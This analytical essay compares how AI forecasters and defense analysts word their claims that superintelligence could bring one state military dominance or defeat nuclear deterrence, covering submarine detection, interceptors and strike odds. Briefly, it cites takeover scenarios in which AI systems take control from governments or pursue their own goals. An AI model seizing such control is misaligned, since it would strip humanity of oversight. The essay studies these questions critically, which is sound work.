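The industrial step is slower than the research step. Aschenbrenner finds it plausible that growth could reach tens of percent a year. If two rival economies started at the same size, and the leader's grew by 30 percent a year while the other grew by 3 percent, the leader's would be 1.6 times as large as its rival's after two years and about ten times as large after ten. Russia can still deter the United States, even though the US economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's.

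In his June essay, Amodei makes a similar argument with a more extreme comparison. He imagines 100 million AI geniuses, with 10 million each assigned to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, and so on. If AI becomes anything close to that, he writes, it is "likely to be the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation". A country with powerful AI facing one three years behind "could be" like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen.

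Taken literally, Amodei's comparison implies more than four centuries of progress from a three-year lead, or about 15 times the pace that Aschenbrenner assumes. He presumably did not intend it as a measurement. But it is an example of an extreme outcome hedged only with the word "could", which readers are likely to forget sooner than the image of the swordsmen.

Amodei's January essay makes a stronger claim under a stricter condition. If one country's military controlled the whole "country of geniuses" and others had nothing equivalent, he found it "hard to see how they could defend themselves", and compared the contest to a war between humans and mice. He anticipated the objection that defenses would improve too, and argued that drones can fight drones and cyberdefense can keep up with cyberattack, but only if the defender has comparably powerful AI. His argument therefore depends on whether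 anyone can keep a monopoly on such AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) were more guarded in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies. They wrote that superintelligence "could conceivably" yield a superweapon, and that if only one state had it, the others "might" be as badly outmatched as the Aztecs were by the conquistadors. They also pointed out that military strength depends on industrial capacity, so a state with brilliant designs but too few factories could struggle to use them.

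Hendrycks and colleagues cite Mitre and Predd, the RAND analysts whose "wonder weapon" appeared in the previous section, for the idea of a superweapon, so the two papers are not independent support for each other. The paper by Hendrycks and colleagues does show that a former Google chief executive and an AI company's founder wrote about superweapons in much the same terms as a defense research organization.

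Pruet and colleagues group AI 2027 with Aschenbrenner's essays as work on how rapid progress "could" give a nation with even a small head start a decisive advantage, though Aschenbrenner wrote "will". AI 2027 shares Aschenbrenner's view of how powerful superintelligence would be, but doubts that the winning government would still control it. In one of the scenario's two endings, the United States and China race each other until their AI systems take control from both.

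Amodei shares some of that doubt. In January he wrote that a country of geniuses acting on its own goals, without any human government behind it, would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world". He also listed AI companies, including by implication his own, among the groups that might misuse AI to seize power, so whoever ends up dominant might not be a state.

### What they write about nuclear deterrence

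Aschenbrenner gives this subject its own heading, which states flatly that the advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". The sentence below the heading is softer ("seems likely"). He describes several ways it could happen:

- Better sensors and analysis find the quietest submarines and the mobile missile launchers.
- Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones slip behind enemy lines, then locate and sabotage nuclear forces.
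- Robot factories produce thousands of interceptors for every missile the enemy has.

He adds that wholly new technologies might do more, such as deactivating all the warheads remotely.

His main caveat comes just before this passage, where he writes that "we don't know the limits of science" or the frictions that could slow things down. He then argues that a decisive advantage doesn't require godlike advances. That may be right for conventional war, but he doesn't return to the caveat when he discusses nuclear weapons. An attacker would have to find nearly all of them, so much smaller frictions would matter. He instead becomes more certain, writing "it would simply be no contest" in the next paragraph.

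Amodei came to a much weaker conclusion about nuclear deterrence in January. He raised deterrence as an objection to his own fears, since a country threatened with conquest by drones can threaten a nuclear response. He answered that he was "not totally sure we can be confident in the nuclear deterrent". He thought it "possible" that powerful AI could find and strike submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or launch cyberattacks on the satellites that detect launches. He conceded that these methods might not be feasible and that deterrence might still work, but considered the stakes too high to take the risk.

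This argument is close to Mitre and Predd's case for planning for AGI, and both would hold even if the odds were fairly low. The head of a leading AI company was about as cautious on nuclear deterrence in 2026 as RAND was.

Amodei also described a route to dominance that does not require disabling other countries' nuclear weapons. A state might use AI surveillance and propaganda to take over other countries so gradually that there would never be an obvious moment for a nuclear response. Most of the argument over submarines does not apply to this route. The route is also harder to test, because Amodei did not describe how a propaganda campaign would give a state control of a government that has its own intelligence services and, presumably, its own AI.

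In the June essay, Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons in its effect on geopolitics, "but potentially even more so", and then discusses chips, alliances and shared defense. He does not claim that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence. Someone who read only that essay could conclude that powerful AI would make a country unbeatable, because it includes the comparison of Marines and swordsmen but not the nuclear objection he had taken seriously five months earlier.

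Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish more explicitly between "subnuclear dominance", in which a state gains the upper hand without overturning nuclear deterrence, and a "strategic monopoly", in which it has no effective rivals. Hendrycks used similar wording when he defended the paper in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*. He wrote that a controlled superintelligence "would possibly" give its owner complete power to shape the world's fate.

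In the AI 2027 scenario, US defense officials are asking by August 2027 what would happen if AI undermined nuclear deterrence, or if a six-month lead were enough to leave an opponent blind and defenseless. This is a reasonable forecast of what governments will fear, and it could come true even if nuclear-armed submarines all stayed hidden and deterrence held.

### An AI company that declines to forecast

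OpenAI's February 2026 paper is similar to RAND's publications. Pruet and colleagues say that they "avoid predictions about timelines or capability end-states", and that disagreement among experts is reasonable. They draw on interviews with senior national security figures and aim to list the technical questions whose answers would help governments most.

They do hold some firm views. They begin the abstract by predicting that AI "will reshape" international security and the balance of power. They also propose, as a lesson of recent history, that deep learning will solve any challenge where success can be measured, given enough computing power and data. Few defense analysts would make that claim. But the authors do not conclude that any country will dominate, and their table of open questions refers only to "the possibility of decisive advantage".

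Pruet and colleagues open with a hypothetical in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, so that by 2040 the field would have made a century of progress. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last one first deployed, the science would be 50 years beyond what planners would have expected at the end of that submarine's life. Aschenbrenner used the same tenfold pace and the same target to predict that deterrence would probably fail, while Pruet and colleagues used them to show that governments need to find out whether such a speedup will happen.

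The paper adds one physical mechanism. Superconductors can detect the slight magnetic disturbance that a metal hull causes, but existing ones are hard to use at sea because they need extreme cold. AI might help chemists find materials that work at higher temperatures, although "no breakthroughs have been confirmed". The paper also quotes Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to compress 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25, and the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that better predictions from wrong theories might slow science down.

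The paper's most useful point about dominance is its distinction between two ways AI might improve. If capabilities rise gradually with more resources, a country that is behind loses little by waiting and has no strong reason to attack. If they jump, a small lead could be decisive, and the country that is behind may prefer to strike first. The paper does not predict which will happen, and it mentions a third possibility, "spiky" AI that is extraordinary in a few areas such as cybersecurity.

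They use an example from military planning to explain how a smooth increase in computing power could produce a jump. Suppose a move looks good for the next five decisions but turns out badly at the sixth. A planner who can see five decisions ahead will make the move, while one who can see six can set it up as a trap. Seeing the extra step may require only somewhat more computing power, yet it lets one side set traps that the other cannot avoid. The example clearly explains how a modest lead might matter a lot in a campaign, but such a lead would not obviously help against a submarine captain whose orders are to hide and wait.

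### The same five points, applied to the AI side

| Text | Claim and probability word | Date | Mechanism | Condition | Where the caveats are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Defeat of a nuclear deterrent "seems likely" | AGI "~2027?" | Sensors, tiny drones, mass-produced interceptors | A lead in superintelligence, ideally a couple of years | In one sentence before the nuclear passage |
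| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Superintelligence "could conceivably" yield a superweapon | None for the superweapon | Faster military innovation | One state has it alone | In the claim; industrial capacity comes later |
| AI 2027, 2025 | Deterrence might fail (a question that officials ask) | August 2027 | Cyberwarfare | A six-month lead | In the authors' notes on their forecast |
| Amodei, January 2026 | "Possible" that AI could find and strike submarines | "Decent chance" of powerful AI in 1–2 years | Detection, manipulation of operators, cyberattack | Rivals lack comparable AI | In the claim, with a general disclaimer at the start |
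| Amodei, June 2026 | AI "likely" the dominant source of military power | A year or two, if trends hold | Millions of AI workers on strategy, drones and weapons | Something close to powerful AI arrives | In the claim |
| Pruet and colleagues, 2026 | Loss of submarines' cover is a hypothetical | 2040, in the example only | Undersea sensing advances ten times faster | AI speeds up science | In the introduction and throughout |

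The AI leaders' and forecasters' texts give more dates and mechanisms than the defense texts, which makes them easier to check. But "could conceivably" and "possible" are as vague as RAND's "might", and only Aschenbrenner describes the nuclear claim with a word that readers would take to mean more likely than not.

Near the beginning of his January essay, Amodei writes, "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood", but shortly afterwards he estimates the chances that powerful AI will arrive soon. Readers cannot tell which of the later claims the disclaimer covers. His hedge in the nuclear passage is more informative because he names the methods that might not work.

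The next table sets out each author's wording on the three claims.

| Author | Powerful AI is near | One state would dominate | Nuclear deterrence would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | "Strikingly plausible" by 2027 | "Will" give a decisive advantage | "Seems likely" |
| Amodei, January 2026 | "A very strong chance" in the next few years | "Hard to see how" others could defend themselves | "Possible" |
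| Hendrycks and colleagues | Researchers now anticipate it | "Might" be overwhelming | "Would possibly" bring a monopoly on power, in Hendrycks's words |
| Pruet and colleagues | Mostly a matter of two years or ten | A "possibility" | A hypothetical |

Amodei and Pruet and colleagues become less confident from left to right across the table. Aschenbrenner is most confident in the middle column because his claim about dominance assumes that superintelligence already exists, while his date for AGI doesn't assume anything. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hedge their claims about dominance and deterrence so similarly that we can't tell from the wording whether they are more confident in one than the other.

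Some of this drop in confidence follows from logic. A state that could disable a rival's nuclear forces would already dominate that rival, so defeating deterrence can't be more probable than dominating a nuclear-armed state. The size of the drop is more interesting. Amodei goes from near certainty in his comparison of mice and men to saying only that defeating deterrence is possible.

### Whether anyone has the lead that these forecasts require

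Every confident sentence about dominance on the AI side depends on a lead. Aschenbrenner wrote of a couple of years, and Amodei's swordsmen were three years behind. In November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explained that Anthropic would start training its next model at least six weeks late to improve security and alignment. He called the delay very substantial, because leading US companies were rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. (StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the passage.)

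At Aschenbrenner's tenfold pace, a lead of 6 to 12 months would be worth 5 to 10 years of military progress, well short of the 20- to 30-year lead he credits for the outcome of the Gulf War. Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also thinks the US lead is short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risks of AI very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the United States is "nowhere near" that far ahead of China. He recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

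The lead could still grow. Amodei warned in January that AI-driven AI research could give the leader a "runaway advantage". He also put China several years behind in making advanced chips in large numbers, which would matter more if progress came to depend mainly on computing power. But whether the lead grows depends on how AI research goes, which is uncertain, and in November the lead was a matter of months.

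Aschenbrenner wrote that security at US labs was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms or the finished models, and he presented a two-year lead as something the United States would have to work for. His prediction of "complete dominance" describes what would follow from such a lead, not how likely he thought the lead was.

A rival might also disrupt the leader's project before it is finished. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner expects "a big incentive" to disable an enemy's superintelligence datacenters before they produce a decisive weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues base their strategy on this incentive. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect rivals to sabotage its project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on datacenters. They think the AI superpowers are already in this position. If they are right,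 rivals could stop a state that is on course for superintelligence before it can use the technology against their submarines.

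## Do the two sides have different evidence about nuclear deterrence?

Even if nobody sabotages the leading AI project and one state gains a long lead, that state would still have to destroy a nuclear-armed rival's weapons, block them, or stop anyone from ordering their use to dominate the rival by force. Writers on both sides have argued about this in some detail, and much of the argument concerns practical matters such as the price of satellites, the noise in the ocean and the number of parts that have to work at the same time.

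### The case that AI could defeat a second strike

Aschenbrenner called this outcome likely but gave each mechanism only a sentence or two. Pimpale (2026), who works on AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes a much fuller case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He lists six things an attacker would have to do. The attacker must keep the rival from launching while the attack is on its way, destroy the submarines, the mobile launchers and the silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He argues that physics rules out none of these, and that deterrence has lasted because doing them at the necessary scale costs too much.

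He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The AI would only need to do most of the design, paperwork and management that go into a rocket or satellite, which doesn't require superintelligence or better robots. A star tracker, the camera a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for engineering and testing, spread over few units.

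Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer analysis, describes what a state with cheap hardware might build:

- Large numbers of radar satellites could watch for the faint wake that a moving submarine sometimes leaves on the surface, and underwater drones could follow the submarines they found.
- The same satellites could look for mobile launchers, with AI sorting through the images.
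- About 100,000 interceptors in orbit, and thousands more on the ground, could shoot down surviving missiles. The United States now has 44 interceptors for this job, each with about a 55 percent chance of a hit.
- Cyberattacks could delay or confuse the rival's warning and command systems.

These layers support one another, since a strike that misses a submarine might still succeed if the attacker can stop the submarine's missiles. Pimpale estimates that a state could have the layers in place two to five years after it gained a sufficient lead in AI. He describes the analysis as qualitative because much of the information needed for a proper calculation is classified.

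A tenfold saving would probably not be enough. Pimpale frames the problem as a cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender is at a disadvantage. An interceptor that costs $100,000 would give the defender the advantage, but that requires a hundredfold reduction. The tenfold reduction he forecasts would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, which would only make the two sides' costs equal.

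The saving might also be less than tenfold. Pimpale cites the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend roughly half to 70 percent of their money on research, development and administration, and the rest on building and flying rockets. If AI did all the research, development and administration for free and changed nothing else, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold saving, the cost of building and flying rockets would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent. It might, because it includes engineers' time and components like the star tracker, but this part of the saving is more speculative.

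Most orbiting interceptors would also be over the wrong part of the Earth when a missile takes off. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay posted on an AI forum, the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably destroy one North Korean missile of a recent type. At that ratio, Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors could destroy about 60 such missiles launched together from one area, and fewer if the missiles were faster. That might be enough to stop the few missiles left after a very successful first strike, but it would not make up for a poor one.

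### The argument that deterrents only buy time

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* puts more weight on speed than on cost. Intercontinental missiles, multiple warheads and thermonuclear weapons each threatened to upset deterrence, but they arrived slowly enough for rivals to adapt. If the United States had acquired a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviets still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike first. AI-driven research could deliver many such changes at once.

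On this view, a nuclear arsenal gives its owner time, which helps only a state that can use it to develop better AI and better weapons. The essay therefore concludes that the United States could probably not disarm China, which has its own AI industry. Russia has a larger and more varied arsenal than China but almost no ability to compete in AI, so it would eventually become vulnerable. The small nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm.

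The essay puts low odds on destroying a rival's nuclear forces outright. It relies more on a combination of a partly successful strike, missile defense, persuasion and outgrowing the rival economically until its political system collapses, as the Soviet Union's did. North Korea is a difficult case for the last of these. As Sam Winter-Levy pointed out in the 80,000 Hours interview, the United States and South Korea together have an economic advantage over it of about a thousand to one, and they still can't make it give way on things it cares about. Decades of Chinese influence through food and coal have not disarmed North Korea either.

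### What the attacker's odds look like

Most countries keep only some of their missile submarines at sea, so this example uses five instead of the earlier ten. If an attacker has the same independent 0.95 chance of destroying each submarine, it destroys all five about 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵). To be 99 percent sure of destroying all five, it would need a chance of about 0.998 against each (0.998⁵ ≈ 0.99). If it also had to destroy 100 mobile launchers, a 0.998 chance against each target would give it only an 81 percent chance of destroying all 105.

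The assumption of independence is questionable because submarines of the same class share a hull design, an engine type and operating routines, so a method that finds one may well find them all. In the extreme case, a new sensor would have a 95 percent chance of working and would expose every submarine if it worked. Each submarine would still have a 95 percent chance of being destroyed, but the chance of destroying all five would be 95 percent instead of 77.

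A common breakthrough therefore helps the attacker, but the chance of destroying all five submarines can never be higher than the chance of destroying the one that is hardest to find. An attacker who wants 99 percent confidence of destroying them all still needs at least a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. The shared sensor reduces the attack's failure rate from 23 percent with independent outcomes to 5 percent, but all five submarines escape when it fails, whereas only one escapes in nine out of ten failures with independent outcomes.

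Missile defense improves the attacker's odds only modestly. If each submarine carries 20 missiles and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of stopping each one, it has only a 36 percent chance of stopping all 20 from a given submarine. In the case of independent outcomes, adding this defense raises the attacker's overall chance of success from 77 to about 85 percent.

How high the odds have to be is a political question. Winter-Levy described a long dispute among nuclear strategists over whether the ability to destroy 90 percent of a rival's arsenal matters. Most academics think it doesn't, because the remaining 10 percent would still be devastating. US policy has long been based on the view that it does, since losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If that view is right, AI could give a state leverage well before it could carry out a perfect strike. A rival that was unsure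 whether its submarines were still hidden might give in to a threat that the attacker would never have dared to carry out.

### Fearon's case that retaliation would survive

In a chapter for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon writes that he thinks AGI, which he defines to include superintelligence, is unlikely to undo the nuclear revolution. He thinks conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk, than a contest of strength. To change that, a state would need either a disarming strike or a nearly perfect defense.

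He objects mainly that nobody can test a disarming strike. Thousands of steps have to go right in a single event that has never happened, and without data no system could reliably estimate the odds, however intelligent it was. Nikita Lalwani made the same point in the 80,000 Hours interview by asking listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president would have to risk the country on a system that had never done this before. Cyberattacks on nuclear command networks have a similar problem, because a trial run on the real network could look like the start of a war.

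The best reply is that an attacker can test many parts of an attack. A state with its own submarines can check whether a new sensor finds them. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), three researchers at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, include new ways of identifying undersea vehicles among problems whose solutions are easy to check. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, they argue that it makes sense to let AI try an enormous number of ideas for such problems, since only one has to work. A state could also follow a rival's submarines for months without attacking, then compare the number it had found with the known size of the fleet.

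This reply considerably weakens Fearon's argument about detection, but it does much less to weaken his argument about the strike as a whole. An attacker that found submarines in peacetime still would not know which decoys and backup plans the rival was saving for a war, or whether thousands of pieces of hardware would all work within the same few minutes.

Fearon adds that some things are unpredictable even in principle. If a general chooses a route by tossing a coin in private, no AI can anticipate the choice. This is true, but a random choice protects a launcher only until it moves, because an attacker who can see it on the road doesn't need to have predicted where it would go.

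He also expects a threatened state to respond. It could build decoys or cut its command systems off more thoroughly from outside networks. It could also put missile submarines in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where no enemy navy can follow them, an idea he credits to a colleague. If missile defense became very good, a state could turn to weapons that don't fly. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about US missile defenses. Pimpale accepts that countermeasures are usually easier than attack, but argues that a state with better AI could find ways to defeat them faster than its rival could think of new ones.

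Fearon's most interesting objection is that the debate resembles Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. For example, air-gapping stops a cyberattack, so someone supposes that AGI could brainwash the people inside the air gap, and smuggled bombs get around a missile shield, so someone supposes that AGI would detect all smuggling. If an author may assume any ability that physics allows, there are infinitely many threats and no defense against them. Racing to get such powers first would not make sense either, because nobody could trust their own government with them.

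This is a good complaint about method, and it applies to anyone who answers every objection with a new invention. But a threat can be real even if it is useless for planning. A strategist in 1930 who refused to consider weapons that nobody could yet describe would have missed the atomic bomb. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) think the most common mistake in discussions of AI is to underrate how much it could change, and the next most common is to imagine godlike systems that can do anything.

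### Geist on computation and deception

Fearon argues from complexity in general, while Edward Geist of RAND argues from theoretical computer science that no computer, however good, could provide perfect knowledge of the battlefield. Geist's 2023 book gives two reasons. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025), a review by a Stanford security scholar, explains them for readers who don't know the mathematics.

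One reason is that the data may be wrong. Sensors break, and enemies plant false information. An analyst needs a theory from outside the data to decide which readings to ignore, and any further data supporting that theory may be wrong too. The other reason is that combining many sensors' readings into one picture is computationally difficult, a problem that reappears in RAND's 2026 study. Extra sensors rule out some false pictures but also make the calculation longer, and Geist argues that the need for computing power grows faster than anyone can supply it.

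Lin admires the book but sees the same weakness as in the later study: the results concern worst cases, and approximate answers are often much easier to compute. This objection is somewhat weaker for submarines, because an attacker who locates all but one could still lose several cities. The defender will also try to make the problem as hard as possible, so the average case may not be typical, but the defender isn't guaranteed to produce an intractable case.

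A new sensor that picked out submarines clearly would be a simpler way around the computational problem, because it would leave little to compute. The attacker needs to combine thousands of poor readings only because no single sensor gives a good one. Whether such a sensor is possible depends on physics and engineering, not on complexity theory.

In 2025 Geist and Alvin Moon asked more broadly what even a superintelligence could not do, in a paper that RAND lists with the subtitle "A Preliminary Framework". Fearon's chapter cites it for limits that come from computational complexity and the laws of physics. Such limits are real, but they may be too high to matter, because an attacker has to solve only the search problem its rival actually presents, not every possible one. Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that people who infer from complexity theory that AI will be weak overlook extra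 computing resources and the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. A commenter in a related online discussion, *superintelligence is not omniscience*, agreed that AI won't know everything but still thought there was "ample headroom".

Winter-Levy cited Geist's claim that parts of a disarming strike may be computationally intractable and then said, "I don't know if I would go that far." So the specialists who expect deterrence to survive don't all accept the strongest argument for that view.

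Geist's argument about deception doesn't depend on theorems, and it is probably the more likely of the two to hold up. He argues that AI is at least as useful for deceiving an enemy as for detecting an enemy's deception. A piece on the idea from War on the Rocks' *Military Deception* (2019), available on RAND's website, opens with the film *WarGames*, in which a computer fills the screens of a US command center with Soviet missiles that don't exist. The "fog of war machine" in RAND's 2026 study had already appeared in Geist's 2023 book. According to a review in Insight Turkey, the machine's methods in the book also include deepfakes and radar deception.

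An attacker with much better AI might see through all of this, but as Lin notes, the defender knows which of its launchers are real and can test its decoys against its own sensors before using them. The attacker has to identify the real launchers from a distance and gets no feedback when it guesses wrong.

### Sensors after decades of compressed research

Winter-Levy and Lalwani base much of their case on how hard submarines are to find today. Seawater blocks radar and radio almost completely. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it and adds noise. The search area is tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Mobile launchers are easier to see, but their owners can hide them under bridges and netting and confuse searchers with cheap decoys.

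People who expect superintelligence reply that these are facts about present technology. Winter-Levy cited a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. At Aschenbrenner's tenfold pace, 20 years of research would take two, so the forecast might hold for far fewer calendar years. But Stefanick's forecast accounts for moves by both the side hiding submarines and the side looking for them. If research speeds up equally for both, the same contest could simply happen sooner.

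There is some evidence that research can jump ahead in this way. Generous and colleagues describe a regular contest in predicting protein structures, where accuracy on the most complex proteins rose from about 14 percent in 1994 to about 32 percent in 2016. Within a few years, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached an accuracy that would have taken until the 2070s at that rate.

But protein folding suited AI unusually well, because researchers had many known structures to train on, a quick way to check each answer, and no adversary trying to mislead them. Military rivals have strong reasons to hide or corrupt data about their submarines and decoys, and Winter-Levy thinks they could even stage misleading missile tests to spoil an opponent's training data.

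More research would not necessarily favor the searching side, either. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists a century's inventions to show how much change AI might compress into a short time. The list includes radar and satellite reconnaissance, which make forces easier to find, and stealth, which makes them harder to find. The United States tracked Soviet submarines fairly well from the 1960s to the 1980s, partly because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits. Winter-Levy thinks that advantage never came close to making a disarming strike possible.

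Experiments and construction would also slow weapons development. Pimpale acknowledges that a research program can eventually go no faster than its experiments, however capable the AI. If experiments take up 20 percent of a project's time and AI does everything else instantly, the project finishes only five times as fast. Someone then has to build the hardware. The US government has discussed a missile defense system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years, according to Winter-Levy, and even that might stop only North Korea's arsenal. AI could greatly reduce both the cost and the time. Fearon argues that a new weapon also requires people with conflicting interests to make thousands of decisions about factories, training and doctrine.

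So today's sensors are a poor guide to what a state could detect after decades of research compressed into a short time. Seawater will still block radar, but that doesn't mean submarines will stay hidden indefinitely, because someone may find another signal. Faster research would not so easily remove the need to build the system and to trust it without a full test.

### Whether the defender has advanced AI too

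Almost every argument for a disarming strike assumes that the defender's AI is much worse than the attacker's. That may be true of Russia, which Pimpale expects to rely on open models several years behind the best. It is much harder to assume about China, because Pimpale puts the current US lead at about seven months and estimates that building the whole system would take at least two years. Unless the lead grew, China would have AI as good as the United States had at the start of the project long before the last satellite was in orbit.

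The lead might well grow if AI speeds up its own development. Pimpale also thinks that researchers who change jobs now spread secrets between companies, and that governments could stop this. He does not say how large a "sufficient" lead is. His estimate of two to five years is therefore a conditional forecast in the sense used earlier, and most of the uncertainty is about the condition.

A defender may not need AI as good as the attacker's. Winter-Levy and Lalwani emphasize that many countermeasures are cheap and simple, such as driving launchers faster or covering roads with netting. Some arrangements for retaliation are even simpler. British submarines carry a handwritten "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch a response if the leadership appeared to be dead.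 Attacking a country's command network achieves much less if the country has prepared to lose it.

The defender does have to notice the danger in time. A hundred thousand interceptors would be hard to hide, but as Winter-Levy observed, outsiders might not notice if a state's AI suddenly got much better at interpreting data it already collected. That would be the hardest case because the defender could lose its protection before it began to respond.

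Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos are less confident than Fearon that a defender could react quickly. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take ten years. They write that it is unclear whether anyone could modify the present systems to protect them against weaknesses that AI finds. They would rather develop many different ways to retaliate, and they think that with constant innovation the United States "could likely always maintain an ability to respond", though this might lead to a destabilizing arms race.

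Other responses are cheaper and more alarming. Goldstein and Salib expect that a sufficiently frightened government might delegate launch authority or build an automatic launch system like Perimeter. Either would make a disarming strike harder and an accidental war more likely. AI could thus leave deterrence intact and still make the world considerably more dangerous. Geist argues something close to this in *Deterrence under uncertainty*.

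### How sure the specialists are

Hardly any of this disagreement comes from facts that only one side has. Pimpale and Winter-Levy both discuss radar satellites, underwater drones and the US Navy's past tracking of Soviet submarines. Both acknowledge that governments keep much of the relevant information secret. Officials with access to it may know how well today's submarines hide, but even they have never seen a superintelligence or an attempt to disarm a nuclear power. All the evidence is indirect, and the two sides differ mainly over how far to extrapolate from it. Pimpale expects recent trends in AI to carry over to aerospace engineering, while Fearon expects states to keep finding answers to threats against their arsenals, as they have for eighty years.

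The authors' confidence doesn't follow the usual picture of cautious defense analysts and bold AI forecasters.

| Author | On defeating a major power's deterrent | What might change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pimpale | AI "might" let one superpower do it | A small lead, or early action by the defender |
| *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* | "Probably not" against China | A rival with no AI industry |
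| Goldstein and Salib | "Unsure" | Better detection, or cyberattacks on launch orders |
| Generous and colleagues | The US could "likely always" retaliate | Failure to keep innovating |
| Winter-Levy and Lalwani | Deterrence will probably survive | Very fast AI progress |
| Fearon | "Not likely" | Something like mind control |
| Geist, as Fearon reports him | Certain that AI can't solve the sensor problem | Apparently nothing, including quantum computers |

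The most detailed case for a disarming strike is hedged throughout with "could" and "might". Some people who write about AI professionally are skeptical too. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy lists the difficulty of overcoming nuclear deterrence as a reason to doubt that superintelligence would bring dominance. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney expects that an attempt to disable an arsenal would leave potentially dozens of warheads ready for use. Delaney explicitly limits this argument to an early superintelligence and allows that a later one might do better.

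Fearon and Geist, the two specialists in war and nuclear weapons at the bottom of the table, use the firmest language in it. They estimate that the odds of dominance are low, while Mitre's "might" leaves the odds open. Grouping all three as cautious defense analysts confuses Mitre's refusal to forecast with a confident forecast that dominance won't come.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani are in between. Rodriguez (2026) titled their interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence (probably)*, and Lalwani said that very fast AI progress "could really change the calculus". Even Fearon says only that AGI is unlikely to produce "high confidence" in a disarming strike, so he leaves open that a reckless leader might try one with less confidence and succeed. The editors' introduction to the volume omits this qualification and refers to "insurmountable obstacles".

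Fearon also goes through the five problems listed by Mitre and Predd, two of the volume's editors. He judges that wonder weapons and a shift in the global balance of power are not likely enough to justify an intensive arms race or a preemptive attack, and he would rather governments worry about terrorists with biological weapons.

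## Do institutional norms, government clients or funders explain the gap?

Fearon and Geist reached firm conclusions from much the same evidence as Mitre had, so thin evidence can't be the whole reason that Mitre writes only "might". RAND's working habits, its dependence on government contracts, and the donors who help pay for its work on AGI could each be part of the reason. If habits matter most, RAND researchers should hedge about equally no matter who pays. If clients matter most, RAND's conclusions should lean toward what the Pentagon wants to hear. If donors matter most, the conclusions should lean toward the views of those philanthropies, several of which have funded work on AI safety for years.

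### Review, disclaimers and planning without odds

According to its *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis*, RAND applies the same quality standards when a project starts, during the work and when reviewers read the finished product. The reviewers may be the researchers' colleagues. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) thank two of their reviewers by name in *Infinite Potential*.

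Review of this kind probably encourages hedging, because a reviewer can easily object that nobody has shown that AGI *will* produce a wonder weapon, but it is hard to object to "might". However, the same reviewer could ask for a word with a defined range of odds, like those in ODNI's rulebook. Review also did not stop Geist and Moon from publishing a RAND paper on what even superintelligent computers can't do.

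Disclaimers don't seem to loosen anyone's language either. Besides the notice that the opinions are the author's alone, the testimony by Mitre has a separate footnote explaining that it is not a research publication. Mitre therefore had room to give senators a personal estimate, and still used "might" for four of the five problems. (The testimony follows an earlier RAND paper closely, so the wording may simply have come from there.)

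RAND's tradition of planning under "deep uncertainty" explains more of the gap. Analysts use the term for problems where experts don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works or how probable the outcomes are. They test each policy against many possible futures and look for one that does tolerably well in all of them, instead of estimating odds and choosing the policy with the best average result. A future only has to be plausible to be included, and "plausible" here means "worth planning for", with no probability attached.

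Suppose backup communications would cost $1 billion and save $10 billion in an AI crisis. A government that bought them would regret spending $1 billion if no crisis came, and one that didn't would regret a net loss of $9 billion if one did. A government that wants to limit its worst regret can therefore buy them without estimating the odds of a crisis.

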